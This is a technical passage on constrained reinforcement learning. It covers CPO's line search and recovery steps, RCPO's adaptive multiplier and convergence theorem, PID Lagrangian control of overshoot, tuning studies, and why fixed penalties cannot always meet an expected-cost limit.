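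Backtracking works well from a feasible policy, because shortening the step leads back towards a point that meets the limit. When the current policy is over the limit, a shorter step removes less of the excess. If the excess is 0.1 and the full step would just remove it, half the step leaves 0.05, and a line search that required the limit to be met would reject every shorter step. In this situation, OmniSafe requires only that the surrogate cost not rise, and drops the requirement that the surrogate reward not fall. An accepted step can therefore leave the policy infeasible.

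The line search corrects only the errors introduced by the simplified formulas. It evaluates the surrogate cost on the same batch used to compute the gradients, so it cannot detect that batch's sampling errors or the gap between the surrogate and the true cost.

Implementation details can matter as much as these approximations. OmniSafe's code measures the excess c as a total per episode but computes the cost gradient from an average per step, without the factor 1/(1−γ) that converts one into the other. For γ = 0.99, this makes the cost gradient 100 times too small. In the two-parameter example, the limit would then seem to lie far outside the trust region, so the update would take the unconstrained step and the line search would accept it. At the next update, with the policy 0.091 over the limit, the code would treat the limit as out of reach and take a pure recovery step. Unlike the update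 in the paper, training would alternate between steps that ignore cost and steps that ignore reward.

### When no step is large enough

The theorem assumes that the update has a solution. In the simplified problem, the shortest step that removes an excess c has length c/√s, measured with H, and the trust region allows a length of √(2δ). In the example an excess of 0.3 needs a step of 0.3, and only 0.2 is available. CPO then drops the reward and moves as far as it can against the cost gradient:

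x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

This gives (0, −0.2) and lowers the predicted excess to 0.1. If the gradients stay the same, the next ordinary update can reach the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues justify this direction by noting that ordinary updates approach it as the set of allowed steps shrinks to nothing. In the table, the ordinary step already points almost straight down at an excess of 0.19.

Recovery steps lower reward, and several later papers try to reduce that loss or speed up recovery. Agnihotri includes the reward gradient in the recovery step to keep the new policy's reward close to the old one's. Wen and colleagues, who trained simulated cars, observe that a batch can exceed the limit because the car was in a dangerous situation, even though the policy acts well elsewhere, and that applying the recovery rule then slows learning. They run several agents in parallel and update the policy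 only from batches for which the constrained problem has a solution, using recovery when there are none. The weakness is that the policy update discards the batches with the most information about danger, although the networks that estimate value and risk still learn from them.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) drops both the recovery rule and the line search. It takes the unconstrained step, then moves to the nearest point that meets the linearized limit. With a slack of 0.05 in the example, it ends at (0.141, 0.05), which gains less reward than CPO's step. With an excess of 0.3, it ends at (0.141, −0.3), which removes the whole excess at once and lowers the predicted reward by 0.159, compared with 0.2 for CPO's recovery step. But that step has length 0.33 and leaves the trust region. The approximations are less reliable outside it,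 and the paper's worst-case bounds loosen as the excess grows. On four tasks, two of them from the CPO paper, Yang and colleagues report 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods.

CPO has no recovery rule for tasks with several cost limits. Moving against one cost gradient may raise another cost, and Lim and Yoo point out that the CPO paper gives no procedure for that case. They add that the dual problem becomes numerically unstable when two cost gradients are nearly parallel. Neither difficulty arose in the 2017 experiments because each task had a single limit.

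### Tightening the cost

The line search and the recovery rule leave sampling error and the surrogate's error untouched. As a safety margin against all the approximations together, Achiam and colleagues constrain a larger cost:

C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0

They call this cost shaping. Since Δ is never negative, any policy that keeps the expected total of C⁺ under the limit also keeps the true expected cost under it. In their experiments, Δ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps. A small neural network learns this estimate from the agent's own runs during training.

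The added cost also arrives earlier, while an agent approaching a boundary can still turn away, and this makes the cost less sparse. However, the margin depends on the predictor, so it is thin for dangers the agent has not yet met and can be very large for those it has. With T = 20, a perfect predictor would add about 20 to the cost of one isolated, foreseeable unsafe step. Under a limit of 10, an agent could then take such a step in only about half its runs, while the true cost would allow about ten of them in every run. In the Ant-Gather task, where the limit is 0.2, Achiam and colleagues multiplied the prediction by 0.01. Without this scaling, a single foreseeable bomb could have added a hundred times the limit.

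Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages by combining what happened later in a run with a learned value function. Because the cost advantages were noisy, they had to rely much more on the value function for cost than for reward when training the ant and humanoid robots. Otherwise the estimated cost gradient was far too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps. An oversized gradient can lead to unsafe steps by making a small correction look sufficient. If the estimated gradient in the example were (0, 2) and the excess 0.1, CPO would move down by 0.05 and leave half of the excess in place.

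### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent gets the most reward by running fast along a large circle, but it incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. The strip has no walls, so only the cost marks its boundary. Between 80% and 90% of the circle lies outside the strip, so the best unconstrained behaviour is unsafe most of the time. In Gather, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple and a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches.

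The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot called an ant, and a simple humanoid. Every combination except the humanoid in Gather was tested:

| Task | Steps per run | Runs per batch | Cost limit | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 3,300 | 0.1 | 5 |
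| Ant-Gather | 500 | 200 | 0.2 | 10 |

The numbers of runs are approximate and are calculated as if every run lasted its full length. A seed is one complete training run with its own random numbers.

TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limit in all five tasks, so the limits did conflict with reward. CPO brought the constrained cost close to the limit in every task and kept it there. It followed the limit almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks. These are the simplest tasks, but they also have by far the most runs per batch, which makes the cost estimate less noisy. If the cost is 0.1 and each run touches at most one bomb, the standard error of a batch's estimate is about 5% of the limit in Point-Gather and about 14% in Ant-Gather.

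However, the published cost curves show the shaped cost C⁺ in four of the five tasks, all but Point-Gather, where the runs were too short for shaping to be worthwhile. When the shaped cost is at the limit, the true cost is below it, but the curves do not show how far. When another method's curve rises above the limit, that method's true cost may still be below the limit. The curves are also averages over seeds, so one seed above the limit can offset another below it.

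A separate test measured the true cost when the ant was trained on both tasks with and without shaping. CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and adding it removed almost all of the remaining excess. This supports shaping as a practical margin, but a lower limit d would also have reduced the true cost. Because the test did not include that simpler alternative, it does not show whether the predictor itself helped.

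### The comparison with a Lagrangian baseline

The main competitor was a Lagrangian method, which the paper calls primal-dual optimization. Achiam and colleagues gave it the same trust region and line search as CPO, so that the two differed only in how they set the multiplier. After each batch the baseline changes its multiplier by a learning rate times the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π_k) − d))

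They tried α = 0.001 and α = 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which did better. The multiplier started at 0.

The baseline usually ended with a feasible policy, but during training it often corrected too little or too much. In Ant-Circle its cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run. Cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. The two-parameter example shows why. After an unconstrained first step, the policy's cost is 0.091 over the limit. CPO would set its next multiplier to about 1.5, while the baseline would raise its own from 0 to 0.0009.

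In the point-mass tasks, Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the cost under the limit but could reduce reward substantially. For any realistic length of training, this version was a fixed penalty of about 1,000, so it hardly tested an adaptive multiplier. In Point-Circle the slack can never exceed 5, so the multiplier falls by at most 0.05 per update and needs at least 20,000 updates to reach 0. In Point-Gather it needs at least a million.

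The learning rate raises a similar doubt about the main comparison. The limits differ by a factor of 100 between tasks, but the reported baseline used the same rate for all of them. In Gather, an excess of one bomb per run raises the multiplier by 0.01 per update. After 100 such updates, the penalty for touching a bomb would be 1, a tenth of the reward for an apple. A rate tuned to each task might have closed part of the gap. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the right rate is hard to find, and they count CPO's lack of one as an advantage. That advantage is real, although CPO had its own settings to tune, including the predictor's horizon and weight.

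The experiments show that a multiplier recomputed at every update can hold average cost near its limit on these five tasks and reacts faster than one with a small fixed learning rate. They are weaker evidence that CPO is generally better than Lagrangian methods. In his 2021 thesis, Achiam reprints the results but calls the comparison "complicated", because later tests on Safety Gym, which left out the failure predictor, reversed the ranking.

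## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and the control of its multiplier

The Lagrangian baseline in the 2017 experiments stored its multiplier as a single number and changed it after every batch in proportion to the excess cost. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) built a complete algorithm, RCPO, around the same rule and proved that it converges to a feasible policy under certain conditions. RCPO needs no trust region and can handle some constraints that CPO cannot. But the proof covers only the end of training. Before then, the multiplier tends to react late and overcorrect because it adds up past violations, a problem later researchers have tried to fix.

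### Three updates at three speeds

RCPO subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step, which gives a penalized reward of r − λc. An ordinary actor-critic method then trains on this signal. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates the value V̂(s) of each state, here the expected discounted total of r − λc. RCPO repeats three updates:

- Critic: move V̂(s) towards r − λc + γV̂(s′), where s′ is the next state.
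- Policy: change the parameters in the direction that raises the estimated value.
- Multiplier: λ ← λ + η(J_C − d), kept between 0 and a maximum λ_max.

In the third update, J_C is the average of whatever quantity the designer wants to limit, which need not be a discounted total. RCPO measures J_C from complete runs.

The critic has to learn fastest and the multiplier slowest. The critic's estimate can then converge to the value of the current policy before the policy changes much, and the policy can adapt to the current penalty before λ changes much. The proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The multiplier's step size must also become negligible relative to the policy's. For example, the policy could use 1/k^0.6 and the multiplier 1/k, where k counts the updates. After 10,000 updates, the multiplier's step size would be 2.5%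 of the policy's.

RCPO moves λ a little at a time, which keeps it from jumping between extremes. For a fixed policy, the only part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ is λ(d − J_C), which is linear in λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its exact minimum is at λ = 0 whenever the cost is below the limit and at λ_max whenever it is above, even if the cost is known perfectly. Solving for λ exactly at each update would therefore make training alternate between ignoring cost and optimizing almost nothing else. CPO avoids this by solving for the multiplier and the policy step together.

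### A substitute the critic can learn

A critic can learn from single steps because, for a discounted total, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Many useful constraints lack this property. For example, a designer may want to limit the average torque of a robot's motors over a run. Each step contributes its torque divided by the length of the run, which is unknown until the run ends. An algorithm could still estimate the gradient from complete runs, but such estimates are noisy and need more data.

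Tessler and colleagues therefore use two versions of the cost. They train the critic and the policy on the discounted total of c, which they call a guiding penalty, and update the multiplier using the real constraint. The policy reduces cost by moving in the direction that lowers the guiding penalty, and the real constraint determines how strongly it does so.

If the discounted total understates the harm by half, this arrangement corrects the error, because λ keeps rising until the real constraint holds, and the final weight is larger. It cannot correct a penalty that is lower for the more harmful policy. For example, suppose an agent has two routes and a limit of 40% on the probability of a crash. On the first route it crashes 30% of the time, after 10 steps. On the second it crashes 50% of the time, after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties are 0.27 and 0.18, because discounting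 shrinks the penalty for a late crash. A larger λ therefore pushes the agent towards the second route, which breaks the limit. The multiplier then rises further and strengthens that push.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The central result of the RCPO paper, Theorem 2, is that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a fixed point whose policy is feasible if every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the real constraint. A local minimum here is a policy for which no small change reduces the discounted penalty. The theorem also requires the step sizes described above, bounded values and some standard conditions on noise.

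If the policy stayed infeasible, the multiplier would grow without bound, and the cost term would eventually dominate the penalized reward r − λc. Policy updates would then amount to gradient descent on the discounted penalty and would end at a local minimum, which is feasible by assumption. This argument requires λ_max to be infinite, because with a finite maximum the reward may still outweigh the cost. Tessler and colleagues say that when the feasibility assumption fails, the discounted penalty is no longer a safe substitute for the real constraint. An algorithm can then estimate the gradients from complete runs, but it loses the benefits of a critic.

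The theorem therefore depends mainly on this assumption. Their example in its favour is the torque limit, where a policy that applies no torque is feasible and minimizes both the average and the discounted total. The theorem applies if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point, which seems plausible because using less torque is always possible and always reduces both measures. The assumption is false for the two routes above, because the policy with the lowest discounted total crashes half the time. It is also false whenever no feasible policy exists. Most tasks with neural networks fall between these cases. A robot may get stuck in a posture that breaks the limit and that every small change makes worse, and nobody can list the local minima of such a problem to check whether they are feasible.

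Even where the assumption holds, the discounted penalty can be lower for an infeasible policy than for a feasible one. Suppose a run ends when the robot falls. A policy that falls after 20 steps at 40% torque has a discounted penalty of 7.3, while one that walks for 1,000 steps at 20% torque has a penalty of 20. Under a limit of 25% on average torque, only the second is feasible. The theorem still applies if the falling robot can lower its penalty by using less torque, but the robot may fall many times during training before it reaches a feasible policy.

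The theorem establishes feasibility in the limit of endless training, but it gives no bound on the cost of any earlier policy and no rate at which the excess over the cost limit shrinks. CPO's bound applies after each update, but it allows an excess that does not vanish. Neither result establishes optimality. Tessler and colleagues note that stricter conditions, such as convexity, could ensure convergence to the best policy, but that these conditions do not hold in practice.

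The RCPO experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. On the robots, the critic's learning rate was half the policy's, although the theorem requires the critic to learn faster. The multiplier's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ was much smaller than both, as required, but each reduction shrank it by only one part in a billion, so after a million reductions it would still have 99.9% of its starting value. Nominal learning rates are only a rough guide to how fast two networks actually change, so this may not matter much, but the evidence for RCPO as it was run has to come from the measured results rather than the theorem.

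### A rover and six robots

In the first test, a rover crosses a grid from the top left corner to the top right. Shorter paths pass more rocks. With probability 0.05, a random move replaces the chosen one, so even a careful policy sometimes crashes. Each step earns −0.01, and a crash ends the run. The constraint limits the probability of a crash to α, which was 0.01 in one experiment and 0.5 in the other. In this favourable case, a limit on the average cost is also a limit on how often runs fail.

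Reaching the goal earns nothing, so with λ = 0 a crash would stop the step penalties just as arriving would. Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6, which makes the penalty for a crash equal to that for 60 steps, before discounting. For both limits, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method that estimated its gradients from complete runs. Since both methods adapt a multiplier, this result is evidence for training a critic on the discounted penalty, but it provides little evidence about how adaptive multipliers compare with other ways to meet a limit.

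Each evaluation used 1,024 runs. If the true crash probability is 0.01, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.003. An agent at the strict limit can easily crash in 0.7% of runs in one evaluation and 1.3% in the next, so one result near the limit is not enough to tell whether the policy is feasible.

The second test used six simulated robots, each rewarded mainly for moving forward, with average torque limited to 25% in order to prolong the life of the motors. RCPO trained for a million steps and competed with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. It finished between 24.0% and 26.7% on five robots, slightly over the limit on three of them (Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah), and at 15.2% on the sixth, Ant. The results for three robots show how much the comparison varied:

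| Robot | RCPO: torque | RCPO: reward | Best fixed weight under 25%: torque | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 2.4% (λ = 100) | 11.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 13.9% (λ = 0.1) | −0.4 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 24.6% (λ = 0) | 3,364.1 |

On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, every agent trained with a fixed penalty weight either broke the limit or barely moved. On Walker2d, an agent trained with no penalty ended under the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward. This may be because high torque early in training raised λ, which changes slowly, so the penalty remained after the policy no longer needed it.

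The results for a weight of 0.00001 help show how much chance affects these numbers, because a weight that small should give the same results as λ = 0. Instead, torque on Swimmer was 37.4%, compared with 30.4% for λ = 0, and reward on Hopper was about a third lower. The 7-point gap on Swimmer is larger than the margin by which RCPO met or missed the limit on any robot except Ant. On Walker2d, the same weight gave 28.4% torque, so the unpenalized agent's 24.6% may have been luck. However, a weight of 0.1 also beat RCPO there, with 13.6% torque and a reward of 823.5.

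The grid of weights was also coarse, with nothing between 0.00001 and 0.1. The experiments show that a few guesses at a fixed weight usually fail and that RCPO usually lands near the limit in one attempt, but not how well a carefully tuned weight would have done.

### RCPO beside CPO

| | CPO | RCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints covered | Discounted totals | Also averages per step and probabilities, if the discounted penalty is a good enough guide |
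| When the limit holds | After each solvable update, plus a worst-case excess | At the end of endless training |
| Source of the multiplier | Solved afresh at every update | Accumulated from all past excesses |
| Work per update | Conjugate gradients and a line search | An ordinary actor-critic update and one addition per limit |
| Main settings | Size of the trust region | Three learning rates and the starting multiplier |

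Tessler and colleagues did not run CPO on their tasks because it could not represent the constraints. They suggest combining the two methods, since CPO could in principle control the discounted penalty during training while RCPO's multiplier responds to the real constraint.

Adding a multiplier to ordinary training can take little extra computation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, timed Lagrangian training against training with a fixed penalty on two problems outside reinforcement learning. The multiplier added about 5% to the running time of a small classification task and under 2% to that of a larger network. They also note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a useful sign that its constraint cannot be met.

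Because RCPO's multiplier adds up past excesses, it can still reflect violations that the policy has long since corrected.

### Why a running total overshoots

To illustrate the effect with a simple model, suppose the limit is 25 and learning to earn more reward raises the expected cost by 4 per update when λ = 0. Each unit of λ reduces this increase by 4, so the cost changes by 4(1 − λ) per update and stays constant when λ = 1. Training starts with the expected cost at the limit and λ = 0. After each measurement, λ increases by 0.04 times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit.

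The cost climbs to 29, then 32.4, then 34.5. The multiplier λ grows throughout but stays below 1, so it only slows the climb. At the fourth update the cost peaks at 35.2 and λ passes 1. The cost then falls but stays above the limit of 25 for three more updates, each of which increases λ further. When the cost drops below the limit, λ is about 2, twice the value needed to hold the cost steady. The cost keeps falling, to 14.9, before λ has shrunk enough to let it rise, and by the sixteenth update it is back over the limit.

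The cost averages just under 25 over the first 16 measurements, even though seven of them are above the limit. A multiplier of this kind can keep the average cost over training at the limit while the policy alternates between far exceeding it and giving up reward unnecessarily.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognized this pattern from control engineering as the behavior of an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. A badly tuned integral controller makes the controlled quantity and the control oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. In the example, the cycle takes about 16 updates and λ peaks about 4 updates after the cost. Stooke et al. saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried with the ordinary Lagrangian method.

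The mathematics goes back to an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the negative of the reward and g(x) the excess cost. If x follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and λ grows at the rate αg, then eliminating λ gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

where a dot marks a rate of change over training. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. A consists of second derivatives, so friction comes from curvature in the reward and the cost. The example has straight lines and no friction, which is why it never settles. Real tasks usually have some, but a neural network offers no assurance that it is enough.

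Updating the multiplier faster reduces the overshoot. In the example, updating it four times as fast roughly halves both the peak excess and the length of the cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw a similar effect on a four-legged robot. Raising the rate shrank the oscillations and eventually eliminated them, but it also lowered the reward. At the high rate, λ followed the noise in each batch and swung between its extremes, so many updates trained the policy only on cost.

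RCPO's proof requires the multiplier to update more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect. In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, Baelde (2026) checked the default settings of three widely used code libraries and found multiplier rates 117 to 167 times the policy's. He treats these ratios as upper bounds, but they are the reverse of what the proof requires. He thinks practitioners prefer a fast multiplier because they want violations corrected quickly. In his linearized model, only a fast multiplier can oscillate.

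### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues keep the running total and add two terms from the standard controller in engineering, known as PID for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess. I is the running total of Δ, which is kept from falling below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is the ordinary Lagrangian update.

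The proportional term responds to the excess at once and disappears as soon as the excess does. In the example, a gain of K_P = 0.1 next to the same running total changes the course of training:

| Update | Cost, running total only | λ | Cost with K_P = 0.1 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 32.4 | 0.45 | 30.8 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 1.24 | 30.0 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 31.8 | 1.88 | 27.3 | 1.30 |
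| 8 | 24.2 | 1.98 | 25.2 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 1.47 | 24.4 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 14.9 | 0.68 | 24.4 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 26.5 | 0.06 | 24.9 | 0.98 |

The peak excess drops from 10.2 to 5.9, and the cost stays within 1 of the limit from the eighth update onward. In the equation above, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can only increase friction. The integral term is still necessary, because without it λ would be zero at the limit and nothing would hold the cost there.

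The derivative term can act before any violation. Suppose the cost is well below the limit of 25 and rising by 4 per update. With K_D = 0.1 and no proportional term, λ becomes positive before the cost reaches the limit, and the rise slows to about 2.9 per update. A proportional term would be negative below the limit and could cancel the derivative term until the cost gets close to 25. Stooke and colleagues caution that derivative control may be prone to instability. Derivative control also magnifies noise, since the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either. They smoothed both the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and compared costs 15 updates apart, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the delay.

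If the multiplier can change quickly, RCPO's design needs two further changes. RCPO trains one critic on r − λc, so the values the critic must learn change whenever λ does. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost, so neither depends on λ. They also divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep a large multiplier from causing an oversized policy update.

They tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks with robots of increasing complexity, and measured the excess cost summed over all updates. Adding a proportional term reduced this sum on every task for all but the largest values of K_I, averaged over four training runs per setting. On the hardest navigation task, the proportional term also gave combinations of high reward and low violation that no setting of the ordinary Lagrangian method reached. It made the method less sensitive to K_I, so a wide range of values worked.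 Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons.

These measurements cover average cost during training, which neither RCPO's theorem nor its experiments addressed directly. Stooke and colleagues gave no new guarantee and left the theory of the added terms to later work. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) supplies part of that theory. It proves that a proportional-integral multiplier is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method when training takes single gradient steps between changes of the multiplier. The augmented Lagrangian method is an older technique that adds a penalty on the squared excess and has known convergence results. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-dimensional problem on which the ordinary updates never converge, while a proportional-integral multiplier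 with a large enough gain finds the solution at every limit they tried.

### The scale of the reward

Tessler and colleagues call RCPO "reward agnostic" because multiplying all rewards by 10 does not change which policies are feasible or which of them is best. It does change training, because the multiplier λ must become ten times as large to balance reward against cost, which takes much longer at the same learning rate. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this in Safety Gym, where making rewards ten times larger affected training as if they had divided every gain by ten.

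To fix this, they rescale the cost gradient at every update to match the length of the reward gradient, so a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence. With this change, learning curves were nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Rescaling also helps within a single task, because the balance between the reward and cost gradients can shift a great deal as an agent improves.

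### What later studies found about tuning

The designer still has to choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the OmniSafe code library, warns that a large value for either may lead to low reward, and a small value to constraint violations. The page of the same name for another library, SafePO, gives an example with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. Under the plain update rule, one such measurement would raise λ to 0.876. This is a quick correction if the appropriate multiplier is near 1, but a large overshoot if it is 0.1.

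The multiplier's learning rate can be much easier to choose outside reinforcement learning. In a classification task from Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 learning rates, spanning several orders of magnitude, led to the required constraint level. The five smallest failed because λ grew too slowly. This result probably does not carry over fully to reinforcement learning, because the data in the classification task do not depend on the model, while an agent changes its own data with every update and estimates its costs from a limited number of runs.

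In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared fixed, ordinary adaptive and PID multipliers on eight tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten training runs per setting. No method was consistently best, and the best one sometimes changed when only the cost limit changed. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, none of the three met the limit on average. They conclude that PID control shifts the tuning problem instead of solving it.

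That conclusion is stronger than their PID experiments support. They tried only one set of gains, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, so an excess of 25 adds only 0.0025 to λ through the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, thousands of times larger, though the two studies scaled costs differently. The running total was also 350 times slower than in the ordinary method used for comparison. The study does show that a PID multiplier with plausible-looking settings may bring no benefit, which suggests that it is hard to tune.

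Other evidence on PID control is mixed. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of training spent above the limit. When they trained a simulated racing car with TRPO, that share was 64% with an ordinary multiplier, 49% with PID and 34% with their own method. With another learning algorithm on the same task, all three shares were between 71% and 75%. Their method adds an estimate of how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly down to d, so the multiplier does not build up a large total early on.

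Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to avoid fragile tuning, and every setting they tried on the racing car beat PID. But the choice of gains made a large difference. Changing one gain from 1 to 0.01 reduced the time above the limit during training from 70% to 20%, which still left one policy in five infeasible.

Tuning is harder with several cost limits. Lim and Yoo tested PID multipliers on a task with multiple costs and found stable behaviour near the limits only in a narrow range of gains, around K_I = 0.001. Each multiplier affects every cost through the shared policy, so correcting one cost can disturb the others. Lim and Yoo suggest that the robustness Stooke and colleagues reported may weaken when constraints interact in this way.

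Baelde studies a different source of oscillation. In most implementations, including RCPO, the policy learns from a critic's estimate of cost while the multiplier responds to measured cost. If the environment changes in a regular cycle, such as daily traffic in online advertising, the critic lags behind the measurements. In his model, this mismatch can cause growing oscillations, and a smaller mismatch is enough to cause them when the multiplier changes faster relative to the policy. In his experiments, a proportional term suppressed most of these oscillations but did not recover most of the lost reward. Using one estimate for both updates removed the cause of the oscillations, but if that estimate is biased, the limit enforced is slightly wrong.

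A steadier multiplier also does not control how much costs vary between runs, because every term in the PID rule is computed from the average cost. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In its results from training a simulated car to drive to a goal, the average cost was lower with PID (13.7 compared with 16.7), but the cost that only 1% of runs exceeded was higher (83 compared with 64).

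## Fixed penalties compared with a limit on expected cost

An algorithm that adjusts its own multiplier can overshoot, and the designer has to tune how fast it adjusts. Fixing the penalty weight before training avoids both problems, but the right weight can be hard to find. In some tasks, no fixed weight reliably leads to the best feasible policy, even if the designer knows everything about the environment.

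### A task with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns an average reward of 10 and ends in a crash 10% of the time, or a long route, which earns an average of 6 and ends in a crash 1% of the time. These averages already account for deliveries lost in crashes. Each crash has a cost of 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a crash, and the designer limits it to 4%.

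Always taking the short route breaks the limit, while always taking the long one keeps the crash probability 3 percentage points below it. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, it crashes with probability 0.01 + 0.09p and earns an average reward of 6 + 4p. The limit allows p to be at most 1/3, which gives an average reward of 7.33.

Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty w for each crash. The short route scores 10 − 0.1w and the long one 6 − 0.01w. The two scores are equal when w = 4/0.09, or about 44.4:

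| Penalty per crash | Short route | Long route | Short route a third of the time | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 7.33 | Short |
| 44 | 5.60 | 5.56 | 5.57 | Short |
| 44.4 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5.56 | All tied |
| 45 | 5.50 | 5.55 | 5.53 | Long |
| 100 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 3.33 | Long |

The mixed policy's score is a weighted average of the other two policies' scores, so it can never beat both. An agent that maximizes its score therefore always takes the short route when the penalty is below 44.4 and the long route when it is above. Raising the penalty from 44 to 45 cuts the crash rate from 10% to 1%, and no penalty makes a crash rate of 4% the only optimal one.

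The result depends on which options the robot has. If a third route earns 9 and crashes 4% of the time, any penalty between 16.7 and 100 makes the robot choose it, and it is also the best policy under the limit. If the third route earns only 7, no penalty makes the robot choose it, because mixing the other two routes earns more at the same crash rate. A robot that can vary its speed continuously may have many intermediate options that earn more than such a mixture, and a fixed penalty can then bring the crash rate close to most limits.

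### Why the correct multiplier gives only a tie

A fixed penalty turns the task into an ordinary Markov decision process, for which some deterministic policy is always optimal, even when the best feasible policy for the constrained problem has to randomize. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that knowing the optimal multiplier reduces the constrained problem to an ordinary one. The best feasible policy does maximize the penalized reward at that multiplier. But if that policy has to randomize, infinitely many other policies also maximize the penalized reward, and some of them break the limit.

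Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins equally often with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. She can't be exploited only if she also plays each move a third of the time. In the route task, the multiplier corresponds to Bob. When it is fixed at 44.4, always taking the short route scores as well as the best mix of routes but exceeds the limit. If the multiplier could change, it would then rise.

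More elaborate reward functions do not help if the reward still depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward of this kind can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold does not, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of goals that includes constrained processes. They recast these goals as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward.

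Skalse and Abate also show that every deterministic policy without memory is optimal for some reward. A designer who already knows which of these policies they want can therefore write a reward for it, but this is little help in finding the policy.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The geometry behind these results becomes clear if we describe a policy by how often it uses each action in each state. Its occupancy measure is

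x(s,a) = (1−γ) × [ P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γP(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ²P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ]

This is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, and the shares add up to 1. Expected reward is then a simple sum:

(1−γ)J(π) = sum over s and a of x(s,a) r(s,a)

Expected cost has the same form, with c in place of r. Both are linear in x but not in the policy's probabilities, because changing an action also changes which states come later.

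Not every set of shares is possible, since an agent can only act in states it reaches. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the shares must satisfy, for every state,

sum over a of x(s,a) = (1−γ)μ(s) + γ × sum over s′ and a′ of x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)

The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is the time contributed by starting in s and by transitions into s. These equations are also linear, so finding the best feasible policy is a linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. The solution gives the policy π(a|s) as x(s,a) divided by the total share of state s. Szepesvári shows that memoryless policies can achieve every occupancy measure that policies with memory can, so the program's solution is also optimal among policies with memory.

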